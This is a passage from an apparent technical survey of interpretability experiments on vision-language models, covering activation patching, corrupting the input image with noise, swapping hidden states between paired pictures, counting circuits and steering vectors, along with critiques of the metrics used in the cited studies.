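Zhang and Nanda show that noise can disrupt a model's mechanisms as well as remove information. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it completes with "Mary". In the clean run, the heads that copy the name gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads then attended to "John" much as they had attended to "Mary". Restoring the activations of the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered the entire logit difference after the replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

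Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to pictures in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* They took pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass, and asked a question with two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" for a pair of faces. The pairs came from three collections, one covering subjects, actions and objects, one covering the states of objects, and one covering facial expressions. The backgrounds can still differ, so the pairs are not as closely matched as two sentences that differ by one word. The team also made pairs by repainting part of a photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and found very similar patterns.

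With these pairs, the feed-forward effects in BLIP and LLaVA appeared in the early and middle layers. With noise, they appeared only in the last layer, much as Palit and colleagues had found. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the pairs more reliable partly because studies of text models also emphasize the middle layers. That argument assumes that models process images the same way they process text, which is one of the things the experiment is meant to test.

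#### Attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA

The team then restored one attention head at a time and looked for "universal" heads, whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average in all three collections. Three of BLIP's cross-attention heads are universal. Layer 3, head 0 links a word to the patches that show it, and for a word such as "angry" it attends to the mouth. This head mattered both when the team corrupted the picture and when they corrupted the text. Layer 5, head 3 mattered only when they corrupted the picture, and in two of the collections it attends away from the object that the word names. Layer 0, head 11 mattered only when they corrupted the text, and it reduces the extreme attention that a few patches otherwise receive.

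In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the result depended on the position where the team restored heads. At the answer word inside the question, the largest average effect was 0.016 and no head qualified as universal. At "Assistant:", the marker at the end of the prompt, some heads had effects of up to 0.4, and six were universal (the paper's main text lists seven). These heads mainly spread attention away from the extreme patches, and none of them picked out the object.

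Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that the marker stores information about the image. The marker's place in the prompt probably explains part of the difference between restoring heads there and at "happy". The model predicts the answer at the end of the marker, so a head restored there contributes almost directly to the output. A head restored at "happy" changes the answer only if later positions attend to that word, and the other heads still supply information from the wrong picture. The zero result is therefore compatible with the attention knockouts by Zhang and colleagues, in which stopping the question tokens from attending to the image did the most damage.

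### Tracing answers about objects

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, returned to noise but added it to the picture itself, before the image encoder. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects in 500 COCO photographs and measured the probability of "yes". They sorted the tokens into seven groups, including the image tokens over the object, the object's name in the question and the last token, and restored one component in one layer for one group at a time.

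Attention outputs at the last token had strong effects in the middle layers. The feed-forward effects moved from the object's image tokens in early layers to its name in middle layers, then to the last token in late layers. Restoring hidden states worked best at image tokens in layers 0–10 and at the last token in layers 18–31. Experiments that add noise therefore do not always find the strongest effects in the final layers. The result can depend on where the noise is added and how many tokens the experimenter restores at once.

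Some of the hidden-state pattern follows from LLaVA's design. Before the first layer, the clean and corrupted runs differ only at the image tokens, so restoring all of those tokens fully recovers the clean run. After the last layer, only the final position affects the next word. The useful finding is the depth at which the effect moves from the image tokens to the final position.

All the questions were about objects in the photographs, so the right answer was always "yes". A component that makes "yes" more likely for any picture would score as well as one that carries information about the object. Questions about absent objects would help distinguish the two.

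Li and colleagues used their scores to build an intervention against hallucination, the naming of objects that are not in the picture. They add the last token's attention outputs from the highest-scoring layers k to those of later layers l:

a′(l) = a(l) + λ Σₖ R(k) · a(k)

R(k) is the restoration score of layer k, and λ sets the strength. The method then rescales the result to its original length and treats the feed-forward outputs the same way. On the hardest POPE questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 78.96% to 85.17%. Accuracy was 78.46% when the method was applied only to the first ten layers and 80.42% when it was applied only to the last ten, which supports the importance of the middle layers. Leaving out the weights R(k) lowered accuracy by less than one point.

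#### Components that separate right and wrong answers

The noise that Liu and colleagues added to the image tokens of their five models, which come from four families, had three times the tokens' own standard deviation. On 1,000 of the hardest POPE questions, they restored the attention and feed-forward outputs of each layer in turn. They then compared each component's indirect effect when the model rightly said "no" to an absent object and when it wrongly said "yes":

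d = (average effect on right answers − average effect on hallucinations) / standard deviation

They counted components with d above 0.3 as a grounding pathway and those below −0.3 as a hallucination pathway, if the difference was statistically significant. The grounding components lay mostly in the middle and late layers, and the hallucination components mostly in the early layers and near the end of the network. In Llama 3.2-Vision, the strongest grounding component was one of the cross-attention layers through which the image enters. Beyond this rough pattern, the models' layer-by-layer profiles had little in common, even between the two InternVL3 models.

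In every model, the grounding components had a positive average effect when the model answered correctly and a negative one when it hallucinated. Liu and colleagues conclude that the components themselves support the hallucinated answers. But restoring a state moves the output back toward that of the clean run, which was wrong on these questions. If Δ is −2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, a component that carries half of the difference has an indirect effect of −1. Nearly any component that passes on the clean result would change sign in this way.

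Restoring all of a pathway's components together moved the answer, on average, about a third as far as the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. Many components evidently carry the same information, so adding up their scores overstates their combined effect.

The team then edited the models by multiplying the outputs of the hallucination components by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and 0.5 in the others. In LLaVA they scaled only the ten strongest, because scaling all 30 cost 9 points of accuracy. POPE has as many questions about present objects as about absent ones, so

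accuracy = ½ · (present objects recognised) + ½ · (1 − wrong "yes" answers)

The last column of the table follows from this formula. The other figures are percentages.

| Model | Grounding / hallucination components | Wrong "yes" answers | Accuracy | Change in present objects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14 / 12 | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | −6 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 18 / 30 | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | −2 points |
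| Llama 3.2-Vision-11B | 11 / 20 | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | −14 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 21 / 6 | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | −14 points |
| InternVL3-14B | 29 / 16 | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | −7 points |

Liu and colleagues report this as a 40–76% reduction in hallucination with little loss of accuracy. The formula shows that for each absent object the edited models stopped reporting, they missed about one more object that was present. They answered "no" more often, which doesn't mean they recognized objects better. The reductions on AMBER, another benchmark, have the same weakness because the team used only questions whose correct answer is "no".

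The grounding components affect the answer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy to chance in all five models, and scaling the same number of random components raised the rate of wrong "yes" answers in all three models where the team tried it.

### Choosing a corruption

The choice of corruption decides what a restored state can bring back.

| Corruption | What differs between the runs | Main risk |
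|---|---|---|
| Noise on image tokens | everything about the picture | states unlike any in training |
| Noise, blur or darkness in the picture | details, or everything if it is strong | some information survives |
| Blank picture | everything, including that there is a scene | the model may react to the missing picture |
| Second photograph | whatever the two pictures do not share | unplanned differences, such as the background |
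| Other words in the question | what the question refers to | the picture itself goes untested |

Replacing the image with a blank or noisy one can show where any image information passes through the model. To find where the model represents an animal's species, the original and replacement pictures should differ in species and as little else as possible.

Which corruption has the strongest effect depends on the features being studied. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) measured how far the activation of selected features in PaliGemma 2 fell when the prompt stayed the same and the picture changed. For features related to reading text, activation fell by 17% with another picture from the same set, 37% with a grey one and 29% with noise. For spatial features, the drops were 7%, 8% and 13%. Another picture had the smallest effect in all three feature groups tested,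 probably because it often shares the property that the features respond to. Replacing the original with a randomly chosen picture may therefore leave little activation to restore.

The choice of corruption does not always change the conclusion. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with noise, a black image or a white one, then restored the text tokens at all layers in Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about relations and locations, the three recovery rates were within about one point of each other. On object recognition, the rate was 82% with noise and 92% with either plain image. The text tokens carried most of the answer in every case, but a ten-point difference could easily reverse a ranking of layers or heads.

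### What a restored answer establishes

If the right answer returns, the restored state was sufficient to produce it in that corrupted run. The state may not be necessary in a normal run, because other states may carry the same information. To test necessity, the experimenter copies the corrupted version of that state into the clean run and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) blurred pictures, darkened them or added noise, and kept the cases in which a model answered correctly from the intact picture and wrongly from the damaged one. They show that the necessity test for the image is also the sufficiency test for the text. Putting the damaged states of all image tokens into the clean run after layer l gives a sequence of damaged image states and clean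 text states. Restoring all the text tokens in the damaged run after the same layer gives the same sequence.

In seven models, restoring the image tokens at the first layer tested recovered 92–100% of the answers, and restoring the text tokens recovered 1–3%. At the last layer tested, restoring the image tokens recovered 0–2%, and restoring the text tokens recovered 99–100%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, restoring the text tokens recovered more than half of the answers from about layer 8.7, and restoring the image tokens recovered less than half from about layer 10. Between these depths, restoring either set is usually enough to recover the answer, so the answer can't be located in only one of them. This overlap was widest in Gemma 4 12B, at about 4.4 layers.

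Far fewer tokens can be enough. The team ranked image tokens by an estimate of how much restoring each would help:

rᵢ = (hᵢ(clean) − hᵢ(damaged)) · ∇ log p(clean answer)

The gradient is the direction in which changing the damaged state would raise the answer's probability fastest. Restoring the 15 highest-ranked of the 576 tokens in LLaVA's image encoder recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. Restoring tokens in random order required about 127 to recover that many.

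A failed restoration does not show that the information is gone. Bhutani and colleagues could still decode the answer from hidden states with a linear probe and the logit lens at depths where restoring the image tokens no longer worked. By then, the text tokens had already taken in information from the corrupted image.

The clean state can also come from a denoised copy of the image. Restormer, a program that removes noise from photographs, corrected 57% of LLaVA's noise errors that a full restoration could repair. Copying image states from the Restormer version into the noisy run recovered 39% of these answers at layer 8 and none at layer 12. In both experiments, restoring image tokens had stopped working by layer 12.

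An experimenter can estimate the depth at which restoration fails in a new model from intact pictures alone. The team replaced the image states with those of a grey picture at each layer in turn and found the layer where half of the image-dependent answers survived. Combining this layer with the average lag measured in the other six models predicted the depth to within 1.5 layers on average. Assuming the same relative depth for every model gave an error of 3.7 layers.

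## Swapping activations between two images

Because noise can disrupt a model as well as remove information, some experiments use two intact pictures instead. The experimenter asks the same question about both, such as "What animal is this?" for a dog and a cat, and copies hidden states from the cat run into the dog run. If the answer changes to "cat", the copied states were enough to determine it. This is a form of activation patching, as is restoring a state in a damaged run, but here the states that were not replaced favour the answer "dog".

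### How the swap works

Call the dog run the original run and the cat run the counterfactual run. Let h(i, l) and h̃(i, l) be their hidden states at position i after layer l. For a set S of positions, the edited run uses

h′(i, l) = h̃(i, l) if i is in S, and h(i, l) otherwise

and computes the remaining layers as usual. S is typically all the image tokens, all the question tokens, or the final position. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) gives one advantage: the copied vectors have the usual scale, so a changed answer reflects changed visual evidence rather than numerical instability.

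Salazar and colleagues measure the effect with the restoration score, where ỹ is the right answer for the counterfactual picture:

R = [P(ỹ after the swap) − P(ỹ in the original run)] / [P(ỹ in the counterfactual run) − P(ỹ in the original run)]

If "cat" has a probability of 2% in the dog run, 90% in the cat run and 46% after the swap, R is (0.46 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.5. The team limits R to between 0 and 1. They keep only pairs where the model answers correctly for both images, so the results may not apply to its mistakes.

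Both runs must have the same token layout. Any two photographs meet this requirement in LLaVA-1.5, but in the Qwen models the grids can differ even when the token counts match. Qwen2.5-VL turns a 640 × 480 photograph into 17 rows of 23 tokens and a 480 × 640 one into 23 rows of 17. Both have 391 tokens, so copying raises no error, but token 50 is in column 4 of one grid and column 16 of the other. Bhutani and colleagues require matching shapes for every activation patch and check that the hook ran, but this example would pass both checks.

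Controls show whether the copying itself changes the answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* replaced the stored image keys and values with those from a second run on the same picture, and the output stayed identical in all 59 comparisons. It also used a picture with one object recoloured but the same number of objects, which was what the question asked for.

Swapping the activations of each token group at each layer shows how image information reaches the final position. If the information moves there directly, swapping the image tokens changes the output before the transfer, swapping the final position changes it afterward, and swapping the question tokens has no effect at any layer. If the information passes through the question tokens, swapping them changes the output in the middle layers, after the information has reached them and before it moves to the final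 position.

### Which path carries the answer

Salazar and colleagues compared three tasks, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B: naming an object (recognition), giving its position relative to another object (relations), and giving its place in the picture (localization). Each task had a synthetic version, with coloured shapes on a white background, and a photographic version. In the synthetic version, the two images in a pair differed only in the shape or its position. For relations and localization in photographs, they mirrored the picture, which turns "left" into "right" and keeps the token layout. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects that shared a question, such as "What is the person holding?"

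The team first swapped the activations of the question tokens at every layer and left the image tokens unchanged. Swapping at only one early layer would be a weaker test, because the question tokens could pick up information from the original image again in later layers. After the swap, the question tokens and the image tokens supported different answers.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answers that follow the image tokens | Answers that follow the question tokens |
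|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | photographs | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Relations | synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Relations | photographs | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Localization | photographs | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

Recognition takes the direct path, while relations take the text-mediated path, and results from swaps at single layers are consistent with this. For recognition, swapping the question tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the effect moved from the image tokens to the question tokens and then to the final position.

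According to Salazar and colleagues, *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) shows that the words naming the objects encode spatial information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that, for questions in which the picture contradicts general knowledge, swapping text states alone changed only 0–2% of answers in nine models.

The tokens a model uses for localization can depend on whether the picture is a photograph or synthetic. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because a photograph usually contains several objects, so the model has to identify the right one before giving its position, whereas a synthetic picture contains a single shape. Adding more shapes to the synthetic pictures would test this explanation. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, used the question tokens for localization in both kinds of picture.

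The prompt can also change the path. The results above come from prompts that end with "Answer with a single word". When the prompt instead listed the possible answers, swapping the question tokens substantially affected recognition in several layers, so more of the information went through the text. The listed words may give the model positions at which to compare each option with the picture. *From Vision to Language* (2026), a knockout study, supports this idea. It found that image information moved mainly into words in the answer options that name something visible. Listing the answers did not change the main path for relations or localization, and neither did rewording the question without changing the task.

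The pattern also holds in Qwen3-VL-32B, where 99.1% of the answers about relations in photographs followed the question tokens and all the recognition answers followed the image tokens. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, with weaker effects from the question tokens.

All these answers are single words. To approximate longer ones, the team began the model's reply with "The [object] is located at the" and included this phrase in the swapped text. For photographs, 95.7% of the relations answers and 87.7% of the localization answers still followed the text. This tests the position word in a sentence, but not a caption or a chain of reasoning, where the model may use different paths for different words.

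### What the model uses and what it could use

The swaps show which group of tokens determines the answer when the two groups conflict. Salazar and colleagues also ran two tests with one source missing. The first is the noise test from the previous section, in which only the question tokens' states come from the intact picture. In the second, they blocked attention along one path at every layer. The table shows the results for photographs.

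| Measurement | Recognition | Relations | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that follow the question tokens after a swap | 3.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Right answers from question tokens alone, with a noise picture | 81.9% | 94.9% | 95.8% |
| Change in accuracy when the final position cannot attend to the image | +1.4 points | −1.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Change in accuracy when question tokens cannot attend to the image | −2.7 points | −34.9 points | −18.3 points |

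The recognition column seems contradictory. With two intact pictures, the question tokens almost never changed the answer, but they were enough for 81.9% of answers when the picture was noise. Blocking the direct path had almost no effect, although the swaps indicate that the model normally uses it. The team explains this as rerouting. The question tokens collect information about the object in every run, and the model relies on it when the direct path supplies nothing. The changes in recognition accuracy are tiny, since 1.4 points is two of 146 photographs.

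Removing a part can therefore make a model use a route it otherwise would not. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes the same problem in text-only models, where a circuit found in the intact model may no longer explain the model's behaviour once researchers disrupt that circuit.

#### Why two knockout studies disagreed

This helps explain why the knockouts by Neo, Ong and colleagues pointed to the direct path in LLaVA, while those by Zhang and colleagues pointed to the text-mediated one. Naming one object is a recognition task, whereas many of Zhang and colleagues' questions involve relations or list the possible answers, and both features favour the text-mediated path.

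Rerouting may also have hidden the effect of blocking the direct path in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and it may explain why some answers stayed correct when Neo, Ong and colleagues blocked the object's tokens.

The explanation is still incomplete. Salazar and colleagues report knockouts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on synthetic shapes but not on the photographs that Neo, Ong and colleagues used. On the shapes, stopping the final position from attending to the whole image lowered performance by 0.5 points. On the photographs, stopping it from attending to just the object and its neighbours at every layer removed a third of the correct answers.

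LLaVA-1.5-7B also behaves differently from Qwen. When the question tokens could not attend to the image, its accuracy on shape recognition fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no picture. Swaps had shown no text mediation for this task. The results may differ because a swap detects only information that differs between the two pictures. If the question tokens must encode that there is a shape to name, copying this information between runs changes nothing because both already contain it, but a knockout removes it. The knockout may also make the model respond as though there were no image, as may have happened in the captioning experiment by Kaduri and colleagues.

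#### What a conflict can hide

Even when the answer follows the image tokens, the question tokens can still contribute to it in a normal run. Suppose the image tokens raise the score of the right answer by 10 relative to the alternative, and the question tokens raise it by another 5, for a normal margin of 15. Swapping the question tokens reverses their contribution and leaves a margin of 5 in favour of the original answer. The alternative then has a probability of about 0.7%, so the restoration score is about 0.007, which is close to zero even though the question tokens supply a third of the normal margin.

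The logit difference would show this, because it falls from 15 to 5. Reporting it along with the restoration score would distinguish a path the model does not use from one that is merely weaker. Salazar and colleagues' recognition results establish that the direct path dominates, but not that the text-mediated path is unused.

### A restoration score of 0.08 with an accuracy of 100%

In the noise test on synthetic localization, the model's accuracy was 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08. Accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct word scores highest among "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", while the restoration score uses the correct word's probability in the entire vocabulary.

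After the patch, the most probable word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases. The correct direction always ranked first among the four permitted words, but it was among the five most probable words overall in only 295 cases. Suppose "left" has a probability of 65% in the clean run, almost zero with the noise picture, and 5% after the patch, when "center" has 90%. The restoration score is then about 0.05 / 0.65, or 0.08, even though "left" is much more probable than the other three directions.

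Accuracy and the restoration score measure different things. The question tokens contained enough information to rank the directions, but the model on its own would have answered "center". Even with an intact picture, "center" was the most probable word in 184 of 400 cases. Reporting only accuracy would suggest that the question tokens fully restore the answer, while reporting only the restoration score would suggest that they contain almost no information about it. Printing the most probable words for a few pairs reveals the problem. Listing the four answers in the prompt raised the restoration score to 0.80.

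### One question, four methods: how does a model count?

Neo, Zheng and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Spectra, studied how Qwen3-VL-8B counts objects. They used 100 pictures from CountBench, each showing two to nine objects, and asked the model "How many [objects] are there in the image? Answer with just the number." They applied four methods to the same question.

The team applied the logit lens to every image token at every layer and kept the highest-scoring word each time. The number the model later gave as its answer appeared among the decoded words for 95 of the 100 pictures. This is a generous criterion because a 640 × 480 picture has 300 image tokens in this model, which gives 10,800 decoded words over 36 layers. By a stricter criterion, the answer was the most frequent decoded number in 79 of those 95 pictures. Numbers appeared at about 31 positions per picture. Only 2.3%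 of the image tokens with unusually long vectors gave a number.

The team then set the positions that had given numbers to zero at the input and applied the lens to the remaining image tokens. The average number of positions with a count fell from 30.8 to 11.8, and the team suggested that the model may use such positions as a scratchpad. The drop is hard to interpret because the original 30.8 positions were the ones they had just removed. If the remaining tokens gave no numbers before the edit, the 11.8 positions are new, and the language layers wrote the count somewhere else. The DeepStack features may also have refilled the zeroed positions.

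The team then stopped the final position from attending to any of the count positions, at all layers, and only 4 of 100 answers changed. The final position therefore does not need to read the count from those positions. It might still do so in a normal run, since other image tokens and the question tokens could supply the same information when attention to the count positions is blocked.

**Swapping.** For the last experiment, they took one pair of pictures, with two and seven children, and copied states from the run with two children into the run with seven. They measured the logit difference between the two answers:

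R = [Δ(after the swap) − Δ(seven)] / [Δ(two) − Δ(seven)], with Δ = logit("2") − logit("7")

This formula gives the scale they describe, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full recovery. They mention only dividing by the difference in the unedited run, which would give 1 for a swap with no effect.

Swapping all image tokens recovered almost the full difference in early layers, but the effect declined from layer 15. Swapping all text tokens showed the opposite pattern, and the two curves crossed around layers 15–25. Swapping only the last 16 or 32 image tokens had almost no effect at any layer, so information about the count is probably spread across the image.

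The four results are consistent if the image tokens store the count in many places and pass it on in the middle layers. The number words that the lens finds may be a by-product that the answer does not depend on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image encoders that count, the information researchers can decode is not always the same as the information that drives the answer.

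#### Which text tokens receive the count?

The swap does not show whether the count goes directly from the image to the final position, because Neo, Zheng and colleagues treated all text tokens as one group, including the question and the final position. If the final position gets the count directly from the image, swapping the text tokens in late layers will still change the answer. They describe the crossover as consistent with the transfer that Zhang and colleagues found, but it is equally consistent with this direct path.

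*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) swapped the activations of the image tokens, the question tokens and the last token of the prompt separately. It used 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of black dots, and measured how often a swap changed the answer to the other image's count. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, swapping the image tokens worked until about layer 15. After that, swapping the last token worked instead, with the strongest effect at layer 23 of 28. Swapping the question tokens had a negligible effect at every layer, so the count passes directly from the image tokens to the last token.

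Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same pattern. That suggests the crossover in Spectra's experiment comes from the final position. But that experiment used only one pair of images, so the exact layers may differ for other pictures. Localization also took different paths in synthetic pictures and photographs, so counting children in a photograph could take a different path from counting dots.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the effect of the image tokens also declined with depth, but it did not shift to the last prompt token. Che and colleagues suspect that the model never learned to pass the count on properly. The model counted the dots correctly in only 24% of pictures, so we may learn little from swapping its activations about how a model counts successfully.

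Training can change how sharply the transfer occurs. *Getting to the Point* (2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to state a count directly with versions trained to point to each object first. Swapping activations layer by layer revealed two stages in both, but in general the transition between stages was sharper in the versions trained to point, and the layer where it occurred depended less on the number of objects.

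### What exactly moves with a copied state

A changed answer shows that a copied state had an effect, but a state can contain several kinds of information, and the change doesn't show which kind was responsible. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, separated them by changing the question as well as the picture. For example, the first run might show a red, a green and a blue square from left to right and ask which colour is to the left of the green square, so the answer is "red". The second run uses different colours and asks about the square on the right, which is black. The experimenter then copies the state of the final position from the second run into the first.

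If that state contains the colour, the answer should become "black". If it contains only which square is the right one, the third, the model should look up the third square in its own picture and answer "blue". In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying had no effect up to layer 19, gave "blue" at layers 20–22 and gave "black" from layer 23 on. The final position therefore first holds the square's place in the row and later its colour. With only one question, the experiment could not have separated place from colour, because the third square would have been the right one in both runs.

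#### Objects and their background

Cui and colleagues also tested which image tokens contain the order of the squares. They replaced the tokens of the left square with those of a right square of the same colour, and vice versa, so that only the information about order changed. Swapping the squares' tokens alone did not reliably change the answer, but swapping them together with a strip of background around each square did, in every layer up to about 24. Each square covered 2 × 2 tokens in a 12 × 12 grid, and the strips were four tokens wide.

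An experimenter who copied only the object's own tokens would have wrongly concluded that the image tokens do not determine the spatial answer, because the image encoder had spread the information over the background before the language model began. Linear probes trained only on the squares' tokens could also read the squares' order from the background around them.

The language layers can partly rebuild this information. The team removed it by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected from guessing. After this removal, swapping the squares' tokens alone changed the answer at layers 11–20. As with the question tokens in recognition, the intervention revealed a second mechanism that plays a smaller role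 in the intact model. Pixtral-12B seems to rely on the language layers even without the removal, since swapping whole strips worked only at layers 8–17.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping the strips in the input vectors had no effect, but swapping them from the first language layer onward had an effect. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the DeepStack features.

#### From groups of tokens to single heads

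Salazar and colleagues swap whole groups of tokens, so their results show the route the information takes but not which attention heads or feed-forward layers move it. Che and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of its 784 heads, 43 changed the score of the answer by more than 0.05. Among these 43, the heads that attended mostly to the image and gave number words when decoded were mainly in layers 18–24. Some later heads attended mainly to the text and appear to get the count from there.

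*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) copies an attention head's queries, keys and values separately from one run to another in Qwen3-VL-8B. Copying the queries changes which positions the head attends to, and copying the values changes the information it reads from them. The two runs in each pair differ in both picture and question, and the pairs are chosen so that each kind of information that could be copied leads to a different answer.

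Swapping states also leaves the tokens' position numbers unchanged. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) points out that copying states between a picture and its mirror image does not test whether a model uses these numbers to tell left from right. Testing this requires changing the position numbers while keeping the pixels fixed.

### Moving states between layers

An experimenter can also keep the picture the same and copy a state from an early layer into a late layer of the same run, to test whether the answer depends on what the layers in between do. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) did this with PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL in *Process then Retrieve*. They asked how many objects a picture shows and measured how the score of the answer changed.

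The ten-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma 2 has 42 language layers, numbered 0 to 41. The team copied states into the last four (layers 38–41) for 82 pictures. The answer's normal score was about 12.8.

| States copied | From layers | Change in the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 2–6 | +3.51 |
| Image tokens | 18–22 | +3.59 |
| Text tokens | 2–6 | −16.70 |
| Text tokens | 18–22 | −0.21 |

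Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image tokens are ready for use almost from the start, while text tokens need many layers of processing. This agrees with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image vectors resemble words in context as soon as they enter the language model.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. In other models, image tokens have little or no effect on the answer in late layers, because the relevant information has already moved to the text tokens. Inserting early image states into late layers might therefore do little harm even if those states were useless. A control could insert image states from a different photograph. If the answer still didn't change, the experiment would show only that the last layers barely use the image.

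The rise of 3.5 shows that the last layers of PaliGemma 2 respond to image states. However, a higher score for one word does not guarantee a better prediction, because other words' scores may rise too. In Qwen2-VL-2B, copying image states from layers 2–4 raised the answer's score by 0.65, but the loss also rose slightly, from 19.58 to 20.18.

The text result has a simpler explanation. The text group includes the final position, and layer 41 is the last layer. Overwriting that layer's output at the final position makes the model predict the next word from an early state, much as the logit lens does. The large drop shows that the answer was not yet readable at layers 2–6, and the small drop suggests that most of the answer's score was already in place by layers 18–22. Neither drop shows how much processing the question's words need. Copying the question tokens and the final position separately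 would show that.

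## Steering the language layers

Copying a state from another run replaces everything in it. Steering keeps the state and adds a fixed vector:

h′(i, l) = h(i, l) + α · d

The direction d represents something the experimenter wants more of, such as the colour red, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Because the same d is added in every run, steering can test whether a property has a common direction across many pictures. It is weaker evidence of what the unedited model does, since a large enough vector may produce an answer through a mechanism the model would never use on its own. Experimenters therefore also need to test an unrelated direction of the same length and check what else the edit damages.

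### Finding a direction

The most common steering direction, d, is the mean hidden state over inputs with a property minus the mean over inputs without it. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 2023 proof by Nora Belrose in favour of this choice. Suppose a later part of the model detects the property with a linear score w · h + b, where h is the hidden state and w is unknown. If w · d were zero or negative, the average score would be no higher with the property than without it, and a constant score would do at least as well. Any detector that beats a constant must therefore have w · d > 0, so adding d to h raises its score. Adding a vector in any other direction would lower the score of some such detector. The proof assumes a linear detector and doesn't show how much the score rises.

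The direction d includes everything that differs between the two sets of inputs. For objects, Deng and colleagues used pairs of pictures that differ by one removed object. For emotions, they subtracted the hidden states for pictures that convey contentment from those for pictures that convey another emotion, such as fear. A "fear" direction may include darkness or anything else that frightening pictures share.

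A direction can also come from two prompts about the same picture, a lens that assigns a vector to each word, or sentences without a picture.

### Layer, positions and strength

The same steering strength α can barely affect one model and overwhelm another, because hidden states differ in length. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Gan, Fu and colleagues searched strengths from 10 to 60 for unit-length vectors in PaliGemma 2, but only from 0.2 to 1.2 in Idefics3, whose hidden states are much shorter. Length also varies within a model. In the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, text vectors are much shorter than image vectors, so the same edit changes their direction far more.

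The layer where a steering vector is added determines how much computation follows the edit. A vector added early can change what later layers attend to, but one added at the final token position in the last layers acts almost directly on the word scores, so it may produce the target word without changing how the model processes the picture.

For each concept, Deng and colleagues took the hidden state of the last prompt token for 100 pairs of pictures and added the difference between the paired states at one layer at a time. GPT-4o judged whether the steered description contained the concept. At the best layer, averaged over six models, steering succeeded for 75% of emotions, 59% of objects, 26% of visual styles and 25% of abstract concepts such as justice. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results raises all four figures.

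They then varied α, and success rose up to about α = 1. At α = 5 it stayed high in the middle layers but collapsed in the last ones, where the team suspects repetition loops or incoherent text. A second score, the similarity between the answer and the concept's name as measured by a sentence encoder, kept rising. This score can't replace a check of fluency, because an answer that repeats "cat" would do well on it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, a 2026 study of models that write text and generate pictures, tests strengths up to just past the point where the output breaks down, which shows how far the strength can increase between a visible effect and a broken answer.

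Deng and colleagues also report a "logit boost" for the target word:

boost = exp(score after steering) / exp(score before steering)

The largest boost, 5.2 × 10²¹, means that the word's score rose by about 50. We can infer little about the word's probability from this, because the softmax depends on the differences between scores. If every word's score rose by 50, the boost would be the same but the answer would not change.

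This matters for the reverse experiment, in which they subtracted an object's vector. The model then mentioned the object much less often, yet the boost for its name reached 10⁶ to 10⁸ in deep layers. They suggest that the model compensates by recovering the missing object from the image through cross-attention. However, the models they tested place image tokens in the sequence and have no separate cross-attention layers. The model might still compensate through ordinary attention to the image tokens, or the scores of many words may have risen together. Reporting the name's probability would help decide between these explanations.

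### When the picture contradicts what is usual

When a vision-language model is asked the color of a blue strawberry, it can answer from the picture or from what it learned about strawberries in training. For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of such pictures, Visual CounterFact, by changing the hue inside an object's outline and keeping its texture and shading. Other pictures in the dataset reverse the usual relative sizes of two objects.

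When asked questions like "What color is this strawberry?", three models named the altered colour in 82–84% of cases. The picture also influenced their answers to questions like "What color are most strawberries?", which are not about the picture. The models were right in 84–87% of cases when the picture showed the usual colour, but in only 38–47% when it showed the altered one.

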